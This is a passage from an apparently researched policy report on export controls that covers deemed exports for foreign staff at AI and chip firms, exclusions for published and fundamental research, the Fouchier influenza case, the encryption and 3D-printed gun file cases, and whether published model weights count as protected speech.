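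The largest gap the auditors found was deliberate. When BIS restricted advanced chips and chipmaking technology in October 2022, it excluded deemed exports from the new licence requirement. An American company could therefore share the newly restricted technology with a Chinese employee in California without a licence under that rule, but needed one to send the same information to China. BIS and the other agencies involved believed that requiring licences for foreign staff would hurt innovation at American companies, and that the benefit of foreign talent outweighed the risk of unlawful transfers.

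The inspector general did not dispute that judgement, but asked how BIS intended to reduce the risk. BIS replied that companies already had strong reasons to protect their own technology. It invited public comments, which mostly supported the exclusion and warned that licensing would disrupt recruitment and force out experienced staff. BIS kept the exclusion. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China's Military-Civilian* (2024) noted that BIS had sought comments on the exclusion, not on a plan to reduce the risk. It also found that BIS had no programme to check whether companies' internal controls worked. BIS agreed to do more outreach.

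BIS's reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to AI. The agency decided it could restrict chip technology abroad without restricting foreign employees at American chip companies, and an AI company could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

The best-known prosecution of an academic for sharing know-how with foreign students is the case of J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked on an Air Force project to control drones in flight with plasma devices. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to technical data from the project, and in 2006 he took project material on a trip to China. The university's export control officer had warned him that the work was subject to controls.

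A jury convicted Roth on 18 counts in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The charges fell under the weapons rules, so the case did not test the EAR's definition of a deemed export. On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data were on the US Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit rejected this in 2011, holding that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

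The case was unusual because Roth had ignored a warning, so it is less relevant to a researcher who shares something without realising it is controlled. Such a researcher is unlikely to be convicted of a crime but could still face civil penalties, which do not require proof that the person knew the law.

### The European Union's rule

The European Union has no general deemed export rule. Under its 2021 dual-use regulation, sending listed software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU is an export, and so is describing the technology over the phone to someone there. A laboratory in Munich can usually explain a listed process to a Chinese employee without a licence, but it needs a licence to email the same explanation to Shanghai.

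The EU makes a narrow exception for technical assistance. Helping a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU can require authorisation if the help may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The test depends on where the person lives, not their citizenship, and on the intended use as well as the technology. Member states can also have their own rules.

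The European approach avoids treating colleagues differently based on nationality. Its weakness is that someone can learn a method in Munich and later use it in their home country, and an authority that monitors only transmissions will probably not notice. The American rule lets officials assess the person before that happens, at least when the employer applies for a licence.

### What AI laboratories would have to do

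Nobody outside the companies knows how many employees of the leading American AI laboratories are foreign persons. The closest figure comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Many must now be citizens or permanent residents, and some Americans studied abroad, so the share who need licences would be lower. Another survey, also cited by Just Security, found that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had undergraduate degrees from China.

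How a control on model weights affected these employees would depend heavily on whether BIS classified weights as technology or software. The 2025 entry for weights is in the technology group. Weights also resemble object code, which foreign staff in the United States are allowed to have, because nobody learns how a model works by reading billions of numbers. However, the *Harvard Law Review* essay says that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. On that view, an employer would need a licence before giving a copy to a foreign person whose country was covered, unless BIS made an exception like the one for chips.

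A laboratory could probably operate under such a rule, because relatively few people need to copy or move the weights, which are files on the company's servers. The laboratory could restrict those jobs to staff who need no licence and let everyone else use the model through an interface. This would not have satisfied the June 2026 order, which also covered access to the models and led Anthropic to cut off its own foreign employees' access.

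A control on training methods would be much harder to manage. Researchers discuss methods in meetings, chat messages and code reviews, so the employer couldn't comply just by restricting access to a single file. It would have to get licences for most of its foreign researchers or divide the research group by nationality. A laboratory with 500 such researchers would need 500 applications, since each covers one person. If the control covered every country, British and Canadian researchers would need licences too, unless BIS allowed an exception for allies.

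Some laboratories may already have deemed export problems, even without new controls on models. Their staff often use internal models that are more capable than the public versions and have weaker safeguards. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that if a foreign employee asks such a model about missile guidance and the answer contains controlled technical data, the employer may have released that data. The risk is particularly high for staff who test whether a model can help build biological or chemical weapons, because they try to elicit this kind of answer. A conventional technology control plan records who opened which file. An AI laboratory would also need to record prompts and answers, because the controlled information may not exist until the model generates it.

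### Vetting or exclusion

In July 2026 Khawam and Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argued in *Just Security* that AI laboratories should vet foreign staff individually, with more scrutiny for jobs where a person could do more harm. Under their proposal, most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would face a review of their ties to certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something closer to a security clearance, with continued monitoring.

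Companies cannot easily do this vetting alone. Khawam and Schnabel note that California law can give job candidates the right to request a copy of an investigative report that an employer buys from a third party, which is a problem when the report concerns foreign intelligence. They suggest that the government hold the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help that agencies may offer AI companies. Vetting would not remove every licence requirement, though, and US policy under the ITAR is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, so Khawam and Schnabel would keep those employees out of some weapons-related tests.

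The case for exclusion is that no background check can reveal pressure that has not been applied yet. In January 2026 eleven US senators asked the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). They argued that vetting cannot be sufficient because China's security laws oblige citizens to help its intelligence services and the Chinese government can pressure people abroad. Their request concerned government laboratories, but the argument would also apply to private ones. The objection is serious because a person with an honest record and parents in Shanghai may still be vulnerable.

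But a ban by nationality would miss many of the people who could leak know-how. It would not cover naturalised citizens, and if it used the deemed export definition, it would probably not cover permanent residents. Roth was American, and Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet atomic spy, had come to Los Alamos as a British citizen. A ban would also turn away many people who pose no risk, some of whom would then work for competitors. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that a scientist whom the government denies a research grant over foreign ties still has the idea, and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere. This argument is plausible, but it does not show how often this happens.

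Flawed vetting can also look much like exclusion. Under the first Trump administration's China Initiative, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). Some academics fear that the Pentagon's plan to screen professors with AI will repeat those mistakes. David Cattler, who ran the agency that vets people for security clearances, told C4ISRNET that such tools are useful for finding patterns, but human analysts still have to judge context and intent.

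The EAR already allow a form of individual vetting, but only for companies abroad. A Dutch firm that lawfully holds American technology can share it with a Chinese engineer it employs if it screens that person for "substantive contacts" with China and meets certain other conditions. Under the rule, nationality alone does not bar access. An American firm must apply for a licence to share the same technology with the same engineer in Ohio. Extending the Dutch firm's option to American laboratories would be a modest change and would fit Khawam and Schnabel's proposal.

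Individual vetting would need a better definition of substantive contacts, however. The current one includes regular travel to the country and recent or continuing contact with its nationals. Read literally, that covers almost any Chinese researcher who calls family in China. If BIS applied it that way, vetting would exclude nearly the same people as a ban and require much more paperwork. A workable test would have to distinguish ordinary family ties from contact with the state, which requires investigators with time to look at each case.

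## Published information and fundamental research

A foreign researcher in an American laboratory needs no licence to learn what is already published, and often needs none for unpublished results that the team intends to publish. The EAR exclude both kinds of information, so neither the control list nor the researcher's citizenship matters. The ITAR and the European Union's rules exclude less. In 2012 the European rules delayed a Dutch virologist's paper that American export law would probably not have restricted.

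### What the EAR exclude

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Ways to do this include a journal anyone can subscribe to, an open library, a conference talk the interested public can attend, or a public website. Charging for access is allowed if anyone may pay. A document that readers get only after signing a confidentiality agreement is not published, even if thousands of people sign.

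The exclusion applies before publication. An author can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, editors and reviewers in any country, as long as the author intends it to become public if the journal accepts it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) gave the example of a paper in a field where exports needed a licence for every country except Canada. The author could still send it to a foreign publisher, because the EAR did not cover technology that the transaction itself made public.

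Fundamental research has a separate exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field normally publish and share widely. Work falls outside the definition if the researchers have agreed to limits on sharing the results, whether to protect business secrets or national security. Applied research and research done at a company can both qualify.

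Suppose a professor in Michigan develops a coating for civil turbine blades and plans to publish the recipe. She can explain it to a doctoral student from China before she writes the paper. If an engine maker lent her its own unpublished recipe to start from, that recipe stays controlled, and she may need a licence to show it to the student. If she and her university later decide to keep the new recipe secret and sell it, it becomes subject to the EAR from then on, even though the student already knows it.

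Work stays within the fundamental research exclusion if a sponsor only checks the manuscript for its own proprietary information or delays publication briefly to protect a patent. If the sponsor has a general veto over publication, the work is outside the exclusion until the veto ends. An AI company's secret training methods don't qualify either, because the company doesn't intend to publish them.

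Both exclusions cover only information and software. The coating itself is a physical item, and shipping a sample abroad can still require a licence.

### Where the ITAR and European rules differ

The ITAR use the term *public domain* and list the ways information can enter it. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), these include libraries, patents, conferences in the United States, and public release in any form after the responsible government agency has approved it. The list in CustomsMobile's copy from February 2026 still includes newsstands and second-class mail, but not the internet. Fundamental research counts as public domain only if it takes place at an accredited American institution of higher learning.

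Universities sometimes confuse the ITAR with the EAR. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, excludes research conducted outside the United States from the exemption. That is correct for the ITAR, but the EAR definition has no such limit.

The European Union's dual-use regulation takes its terms from the Wassenaar lists. Technology is *in the public domain* if someone has made it available without restrictions on further dissemination, other than copyright. This is close to the American definition of "published". *Basic scientific research* means experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. It is narrower than the American category of fundamental research because of this limit on practical aims, and wider because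 researchers do not have to be free to publish their results.

The table shows how the rules would probably treat four cases, assuming that the information is on the relevant control list and that a licence is required for the recipient's country.

| Case | EAR | ITAR | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers send a colleague abroad some results that they are free to publish | No licence | Licence, because a company is not a university | Licence, unless the research was basic |
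| A university team sends a co-author abroad its unpublished applied research | No licence | Unclear, because the definition covers applied research but also refers to information that is "published" | Licence |
| A scientist presents new applied results at an open conference in Tokyo | No licence | Licence, because the list names only conferences in the United States | Unclear, because the talk itself makes the results public |
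| A firm sends abroad basic research that it keeps secret | Licence | Licence | No licence |

The last row is the only one where European law is more permissive. That case may be rare, since a firm that keeps its research secret usually has a practical aim.

### From bubble memory to Directive 189

The American rule came out of several disputes around 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* describes two from February 1980, both over meetings that were not secret. The American Vacuum Society learned that it needed an export licence to admit scientists from Communist countries to a conference it was sponsoring on bubble memory, a way of storing computer data magnetically. The State Department also told the organisers of a larger meeting on fusion that it would deny visas to eight Soviet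 scientists.

In December 1981 the State Department asked four universities to restrict a visit by N. V. Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert. He was to see only theoretical work and nothing that the Pentagon had funded, even if it was unclassified. Stanford replied that it could not receive him on those terms, and the two sides never found a compromise. Cryptographers did reach a compromise with the National Security Agency, which invited them to submit papers voluntarily for review before publication. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a five-member committee that included only two agency appointees.

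The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel on the problem under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The Pentagon was one of the panel's sponsors. In 1982 the panel reported that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through open scientific communication. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying the small part that needed protection.

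The Corson panel also described a grey area between the two. It covered fast-moving fields with direct military uses, where the information would soon give the Soviet Union a significant advantage and was hard to get elsewhere. For federally funded work of this kind, the panel would have allowed contracts that kept some foreign nationals out of the project and gave the government 60 days to comment on manuscripts, but left the university the right to publish.

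President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 21, 1985, did not include a grey area between open and classified research. Under the directive, agencies that want to restrict federally funded fundamental research for national security reasons have to classify it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). Classified work needs security clearances and separate facilities, and many universities refuse to have it on campus, so an agency has to be fairly sure that secrecy is worth the trouble. Scientists also know before they begin whether their work is restricted, which Fogleman and Viator considered the main advantage of classification over export controls on unclassified data.

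The directive makes an exception for restrictions in statutes, so it does not override export control law. It also covers only government-funded research, whereas the exclusion in the EAR applies regardless of who funds the research.

### The directive in 2026

Directive 189 still appears to be in force. The Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), which helps Pentagon officials assess grant applications, uses the directive's definition of fundamental research. The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2025 that the directive's framework "has largely persisted". It also cited a 2024 report in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded that the directive's principles remained valid even though civilian research now mattered more to military power and China had become a much stronger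 competitor.

The government increasingly restricts who takes part in fundamental research. The Pentagon will not fund such research if it involves collaboration with organisations on any of 13 lists, including BIS's Entity List. Co-authorship with someone from a listed organisation does not by itself disqualify an application, though past co-authorship can require safeguards. In *Protecting American Innovation*, Keiser (2026), chief of research security at the National Science Foundation (NSF), told a House committee that the NSF intends to adopt a similar ban in the 2027 fiscal year.

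These rules comply with the letter of Directive 189 because they leave the results unrestricted. A listed Chinese university cannot join the project, but it can read the paper. The NSF has gone further since 2025 by phasing in a review of grant proposals that considers foreseeable national security problems with the research itself, as well as the applicants' foreign ties. The review, which began with quantum information science, may prevent research from being done at all, without anyone having to classify it.

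A president could also revoke the directive without asking Congress. This would not immediately change the EAR, but BIS can amend the exclusions because they are its own regulations.

### Why leave knowledge free?

Export controls on information that anyone can look up are mostly futile. A foreign weapons laboratory can buy the journal, and a licence requirement would hinder researchers who obey the law. This justifies exempting facts that are already public. But the American exclusions also exempt first publication, when a control could still work.

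It is also not always clear what is already public. Someone who collects ten useful facts from forty years of journals and puts them in the right order may have produced something no reader had before. Just Security points out that AI models can do this on request, and that an answer written for one user does not automatically count as published, even if every fact in it has been.

Another argument is that open science helps the country that practises it more than it helps rivals. Fogleman and Viator thought the United States would do better to keep its tradition of open research than to imitate the closed Soviet system, because scientists who are unsure whether they may share an idea become cautious. Some historical cases support this argument. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both declassified parts of their fusion research, which, according to Wallerstein, is generally credited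 with advancing the field. The United States also published much of its radar research after the Second World War. This greatly benefited American industry and universities, but the Soviet Union used the research too.

The weakness of the argument, as the radar example shows, is that rivals read the same papers. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) complains that some foreign governments exploit open research to avoid paying for their own. This objection is stronger now than it was in 1985, because China has a large civilian industry that can turn published results into products. But China also publishes a great deal that Americans can read, and the studies of lasers and atomic bombs suggest that readers often can't build a device from a paper alone. Nobody seems to have measured the balance well, and the NSF is still paying for research into how large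 the risks are.

Some people object to requiring licenses for scientific inquiry even where it would work, because they think officials should not decide what scientists may study or say. Officials also tend to find military value everywhere, as the Militarily Critical Technologies List showed. But few people would apply the principle without exception. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody creates it, and the government oversees some fundamental research in biology because of the risk to public health. Even Fogleman and Viator believed that the Pentagon's controls on scientific information were constitutional, though unwise. People disagree about how dangerous a result has to be before the state may step in, and about who should judge that.

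### Freeing an item by publishing it

A chip engineer who emails an unpublished, controlled process recipe to a customer in Shanghai without a licence may have committed a crime. But if her company posts the same recipe on its public website, the EAR no longer cover it, even though posting it helps China far more because every Chinese chipmaker can then read it.

The exemption for published information is less risky than it looks, because companies rarely give away valuable secrets. A firm that has spent years developing a method wants to keep it from competitors at home and abroad, and the government can usually rely on that. Publication also gives American firms the method, whereas a private sale to a buyer in Shanghai would not. Requiring a licence to publish would also restrict speech much more directly than requiring one to sell.

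The rule works less well when the owner wants the information to spread. Academics gain credit by publishing, activists may publish for a cause, and a company may give away something its rivals sell, as developers of open-weight models do. BIS has made exceptions for certain encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, which stay under the EAR even after someone posts them online. The definition of "published" has no other exceptions of this kind.

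The definition also applies regardless of who published the information or whether they had the right to. Read literally, it covers a recipe that a thief posts online. The thief might go to prison for stealing the recipe, but everyone else could then pass it on without an export licence.

This gives researchers an incentive to publish. A laboratory that is unsure whether a method is controlled can avoid the question by publishing it, but has to comply with the EAR if it keeps the method to itself out of caution. The regulation also sets no deadline for results that are "intended to be published", so a team could share them with foreign colleagues for years while postponing the paper, though it would need to be able to show that it really intended to publish.

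### When an author has to ask first

Under the EAR, publishing an unclassified paper normally requires no permission, though other laws and contracts can still require it. Classified information is never "published" in the legal sense, even if it has leaked widely.

A grant may also require a researcher to get clearance before publishing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) discussed a paper from a project whose Energy Department grant had this requirement. The EAR did not apply to sending out the paper, but an author who ignored the grant's conditions could face penalties under other laws. The current regulation is somewhat stricter, because results subject to such a condition qualify as fundamental research only once the researchers have satisfied it.

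Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office sends applications with possible military uses to the Pentagon and can forbid inventors to disclose their inventions, even if they never agreed to any restriction. Wallerstein reports that in the 1979 fiscal year, defence agencies reviewed about 5 percent of more than 100,000 applications, which led to 243 new secrecy orders, about 40 of them on unclassified research. A patent application under a secrecy order is not exempt from the EAR.

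The ITAR are harder to interpret. They mention government approval for public release in general, but not for release through libraries or bookshops, so an author could argue that publishing a book requires no permission. In 2015 the State Department proposed an explicit requirement to get authorisation before putting technical data into the public domain, but it never adopted the proposal.

In the European Union, a manuscript on a listed subject is not in the public domain until it is published. The EU regulation has no equivalent of the American provision for manuscripts, so an author who emails an unpublished manuscript to an editor outside the EU may need an export licence, unless the research is basic.

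### Ron Fouchier's influenza paper

This question reached the courts because of work on H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. They introduced three mutations into the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times. By the end it could spread through the air to ferrets in neighbouring cages, though none of the ferrets infected this way died.

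Fouchier submitted the paper to the American journal *Science* in 2011. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing it without the details that would let others repeat the experiment. In March 2012, after seeing a revised version and hearing more about the benefits, the board voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing it in full.

Dutch officials told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the final manuscript to *Science*, because H5N1 and the technology for producing it were on the EU's control list. He considered publishing without one, but applied under protest. The Dutch government granted the licence in April 2012, and the paper appeared in June.

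Erasmus then challenged the requirement itself, arguing that the work was basic scientific research and that its methods were already in the public domain. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that the researchers had a practical aim because they had set out to make the virus transmissible through the air. It also held that the group had selected and combined known methods in a new way. The court thought that judges should read the exceptions narrowly, since the regulation's purpose was to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

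The first ground is questionable. Fouchier made the virus airborne to learn whether this could happen in nature and which mutations to watch for. Almost any experiment has a practical aim if producing the effect under study counts as one. The second ground is more convincing, because a tested sequence of steps can save a reader years of work, even if each step is in a textbook.

In July 2015 the Amsterdam court of appeal set the judgment aside without deciding either point. It held that Erasmus no longer had a legal interest in the case because the government had granted the licence.

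Under the EAR, a laboratory in Michigan could have sent the same manuscript to a foreign journal without a licence, because the authors intended to publish it. To stop the paper, an American agency would have had to classify the work or persuade the authors not to publish it. Classification is poorly suited to such cases. Agencies are supposed to consider it before they award a grant, but some dangerous results come as a surprise, and by then students and foreign colleagues may already know them. Classification would also have done little to stop Fouchier, who had American funding but worked in Rotterdam.

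The Dutch approach at least lets an official review a dangerous recipe before it is published. But the official has to judge it quickly, and the American board's reversal within four months suggests that even specialists find this difficult. Holding back a paper may also do less good if the main obstacle to making biological weapons is finding skilled people rather than written protocols, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues. Still, a mistaken refusal can be corrected later, unlike the publication of a dangerous recipe.

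The appeal ruling did not settle the scope of the European exceptions. A virologist in the EU emailing a similar manuscript to an American editor must still ask the national licensing authority or risk sending it without asking.

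## Encryption code, gun files and free speech

The EAR generally doesn't control published material, with two exceptions: it still controls some encryption software and some files used to make guns. A person can study either kind of file to learn how something works, and a machine can run it without anyone understanding it. American officials and courts have argued about these files since the early 1990s, and their decisions are the closest precedents for published model weights.

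### A book and a disk

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition under the ITAR, because the government feared losing its ability to read foreign communications.

In February 1994 an American engineer, Philip Karn, asked the State Department whether the ITAR covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption algorithms. The department replied that the book was not covered. A week later Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code, and the department classified it as a defence article. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued.

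In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code as speech. He then applied the fairly lenient test that the Supreme Court had used in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. He chose it because the government wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages and did not object to any idea in the code. Under *O'Brien*, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it may not restrict speech more than that interest requires.

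Karn objected that the restriction was pointless because the code was already available on the internet and abroad. Richey refused to second-guess what he saw as the President's foreign policy judgement. Karn conceded that encrypting something with the code in the book took more time and effort than using the disk, because someone first had to type it in or scan it. Richey considered this a rational basis for treating the book and the disk differently. But the extra effort was small and surely wouldn't have stopped a foreign intelligence service. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the encryption rules had moved to the Commerce Department.

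### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the State Department controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that is hard to reverse. He thought this was absurd, because it is easy to build an encryption program around a hash function. To prove it, he wrote one called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in under four pages of source code, and in English instructions that followed the code line by line. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. After he sued, it conceded that the paper needed no licence, but it continued to control the code and the instructions.

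A district court ruled for Bernstein. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The department's new rules again allowed the export of printed code and controlled the same code on a disk, but the department reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Bernstein's victory by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that it could regulate code because code can control a computer without informing anybody. The majority replied that a computer cannot run source code until it has been translated into object code, and that programmers write source code partly for other people to read. It also rejected the idea that "even one drop of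 'direct functionality'" removes constitutional protection. It noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not allow the government to license speech.

The regulations therefore amounted to a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely accept. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the President. Rejected applicants could not go to court.

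The ruling was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" that grew out of it. The majority expressed no opinion on object code. It also did not consider whether a real emergency could justify stopping publication, because the government had not claimed that Snuffle posed one. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a functional tool, and one of the two judges in the majority saw merit in that view, according to the Internet Library.

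The opinion also lost its legal force within five months. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court sent the case back in April 2000, and Bernstein filed a new complaint arguing that the rules were still too burdensome. That challenge failed in 2003. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein says the State Department settled with Bernstein, which does not match this record.

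*Junger v. Daley* is the surviving appellate decision on encryption exports. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post an encryption program on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could print it in a textbook but would need a licence to export it electronically, according to the American Journalism Review's *First Amendment Watch*. A district judge ruled in 1998 that the First Amendment did not protect such code because people write it to perform a task, not to communicate. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000. It held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, but that the government could still restrict it by meeting a test like the one in *Karn*. The rules had changed by then, and the lower court had to reconsider the case.

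A year later, the Second Circuit also held that the First Amendment covered a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, but it upheld an order against distributing the program. These rulings give source code some protection, though a government with a good enough reason can still control it.

### How encryption code became free

Under the 1996 rules, the usual exclusions for published software and fundamental research did not apply to encryption. Posting an encryption program on a website counted as exporting it, unless the author took precautions to stop people abroad from downloading it.

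The Commerce Department gave up most of this in January 2000. It said in the Federal Register (2000) that it wanted to take account of the "open source" approach to software development. Programmers could now post encryption source code without prior review if they told the department where it was and charged no royalties on commercial products made with it. The lawsuits and pressure from software companies probably contributed to this change, though it is hard to say how much.

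The current rule is looser still. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), publicly available encryption source code is outside the EAR even if its author charges royalties. The only remaining condition concerns "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. A developer who posts such code has to notify BIS and the National Security Agency by emailing them its web address or a copy, as the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains. The developer does not have to wait for permission, so Bernstein could post Snuffle today and would have to send at most one email.

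The rule for object code is slightly stricter. A compiled encryption program that anyone can download is outside the EAR only if its source code is public too. A company that gives away its encryption app but keeps the source code secret must therefore still comply with the EAR, although it may not need a licence.

### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, posted files for making a single-shot, mostly plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether posting them was an unlicensed export under the ITAR. The organisation complied, but other people had already copied the files.

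Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for a court order allowing it to publish its gun files while the case continued. A district court refused, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2016, largely because nobody could undo the publication if it later proved unlawful. It did not decide whether the files were speech. The ruling only denied Defense Distributed the order it wanted, although Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes the court as upholding an injunction against distributing the files.

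The government changed its position in 2018 and agreed in a settlement to let Defense Distributed publish. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle stopped the plan. In January 2020 the State Department moved most non-military firearms to the Commerce Department's list. Under the EAR, anyone could have released a gun file from export controls just by posting it. To prevent this, BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) added an exception to the definition of "published".

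Despite the exception, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued again. In March 2020 the Seattle judge blocked the transfer of the gun files, which kept them under the stricter ITAR. 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security Imposes EAR Restrictions* incorrectly reports that the injunction stopped the government from enforcing the ITAR. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions and lifted the injunction, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate, BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). BIS has controlled the files since May 26, 2021.

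The exception, paragraph (c) of section 734.7, still appears in the eCFR text of August 2026. It keeps software or technology under the EAR after publication if three things are true:

- it is for producing a complete firearm, or a frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), of a type on certain control list entries;
- somebody has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format;
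- it is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that will make the gun or the part.

A file of printer instructions for a pistol frame meets all three conditions, but a drawing of the same frame in a gunsmithing magazine and a file for a plastic grip do not. A book that printed the machine instructions line by line would apparently also be free of the controls, since the exception covers only internet posts. So Karn's distinction between a book and a disk still applies to guns, twenty years after BIS dropped it for encryption.

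Design files are harder to classify. A hobbyist usually draws a part in a computer-aided design (CAD) program, then converts the drawing into printer instructions with other software. On a strict reading, the drawing isn't ready for insertion until someone has converted it. BIS reads the exception more broadly and requires a licence to post any CAD file that "once converted will be in an executable code" for making a firearm, according to guidance quoted by The Truth About Guns. That reading makes sense, because conversion takes a few clicks, but it stretches the words of the regulation. The gun-control group Everytown considered the exception inadequate in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*.

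The 2020 text named one control list entry, and BIS added three more in 2024. BIS's later *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* rescinded the tighter licence requirements of 2024 but did not change the definition of "published".

### When publication does not free a file

The gun rule suggests that publishing a file does not free it from export controls if a machine can make the controlled object from it with little further skill from the user, although BIS has never stated this as a general principle. Bucy's task force doubted that documents could replace teaching, but instructions for a 3D printer leave the user little to learn. The user needs a printer and some plastic, and may fail a few times, but does not need a gunsmith's training.

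The table shows how far the current rules follow this principle once anyone can download the file.

| File | What the recipient still needs | Status under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a pistol frame | A gunsmith's skill and tools | Free |
| Printer instructions for the same frame | A printer and material | Controlled |
| Encryption source code | A compiler and some programming skill | Free, sometimes after an email |
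| Encryption object code | A computer | Free if the source code is public |
| Model weights | The architecture and enough computing power | Free, because neither exception covers them |

Encryption object code does not fit the principle, since it takes less skill to use than a gun file but is still free of controls. This may be because banks, shops and ordinary internet users had come to depend on encryption, so restricting it did visible harm to Americans. Another explanation is that controls could no longer achieve much because good encryption was available from websites around the world, but this seems weaker because people had also copied the gun files widely before 2020. If the first explanation is right, officials weigh what a file is good for as well as how easily it runs.

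Model weights look more like printer instructions than like a drawing. Someone can run downloaded weights without knowing how to train a model, and an ordinary computer is enough for small models. If BIS controlled a type of model and wanted to apply the gun rule to it, it could add a paragraph keeping "ready to run" weights under the EAR after publication. BIS would face the same problem as with CAD files, since developers can post weights in pieces or in a format that needs converting.

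The encryption rule would instead leave published weights uncontrolled, perhaps with a requirement to email the government. But it exempts object code only if the source code is also public, and that condition would be hard to apply to models. The nearest equivalent of source code for a model is its training code and data, which developers who release weights often keep private. Copying the condition literally would therefore leave many open-weight models under control. It would also give developers a reason to publish their training methods, which an export control agency might object to even more than the release of weights.

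### Are model weights speech?

An export control on publishing weights would almost certainly be challenged in court. During a government consultation in 2024, a group of organisations led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that such controls might violate the First Amendment and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

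Their case relies mainly on *Bernstein* and the decisions that followed it. They argue that if source code can be partly functional and still be protected, weights should not automatically lose protection for being functional. The Ninth Circuit panel also valued source code because other cryptographers could compile it and test the author's claims. Researchers similarly use published weights to check a paper's results or look for flaws in a model.

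Rozenshtein disagrees, arguing that *Bernstein* protected source code because people write it to be read, whereas weights serve mainly to make a computer run a model. Snuffle fitted on four pages, but a model with 70 billion weights would fill 14 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page. Even a skilled engineer cannot understand billions of numbers by looking at them. In this respect weights resemble object code, on which the panel took no position.

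He also borrows an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr against the reasoning in *Junger*. A padlock does not become speech just because handing it to someone may be the best way to explain it. Every object conveys information about itself, so calling one expressive requires some further reason.

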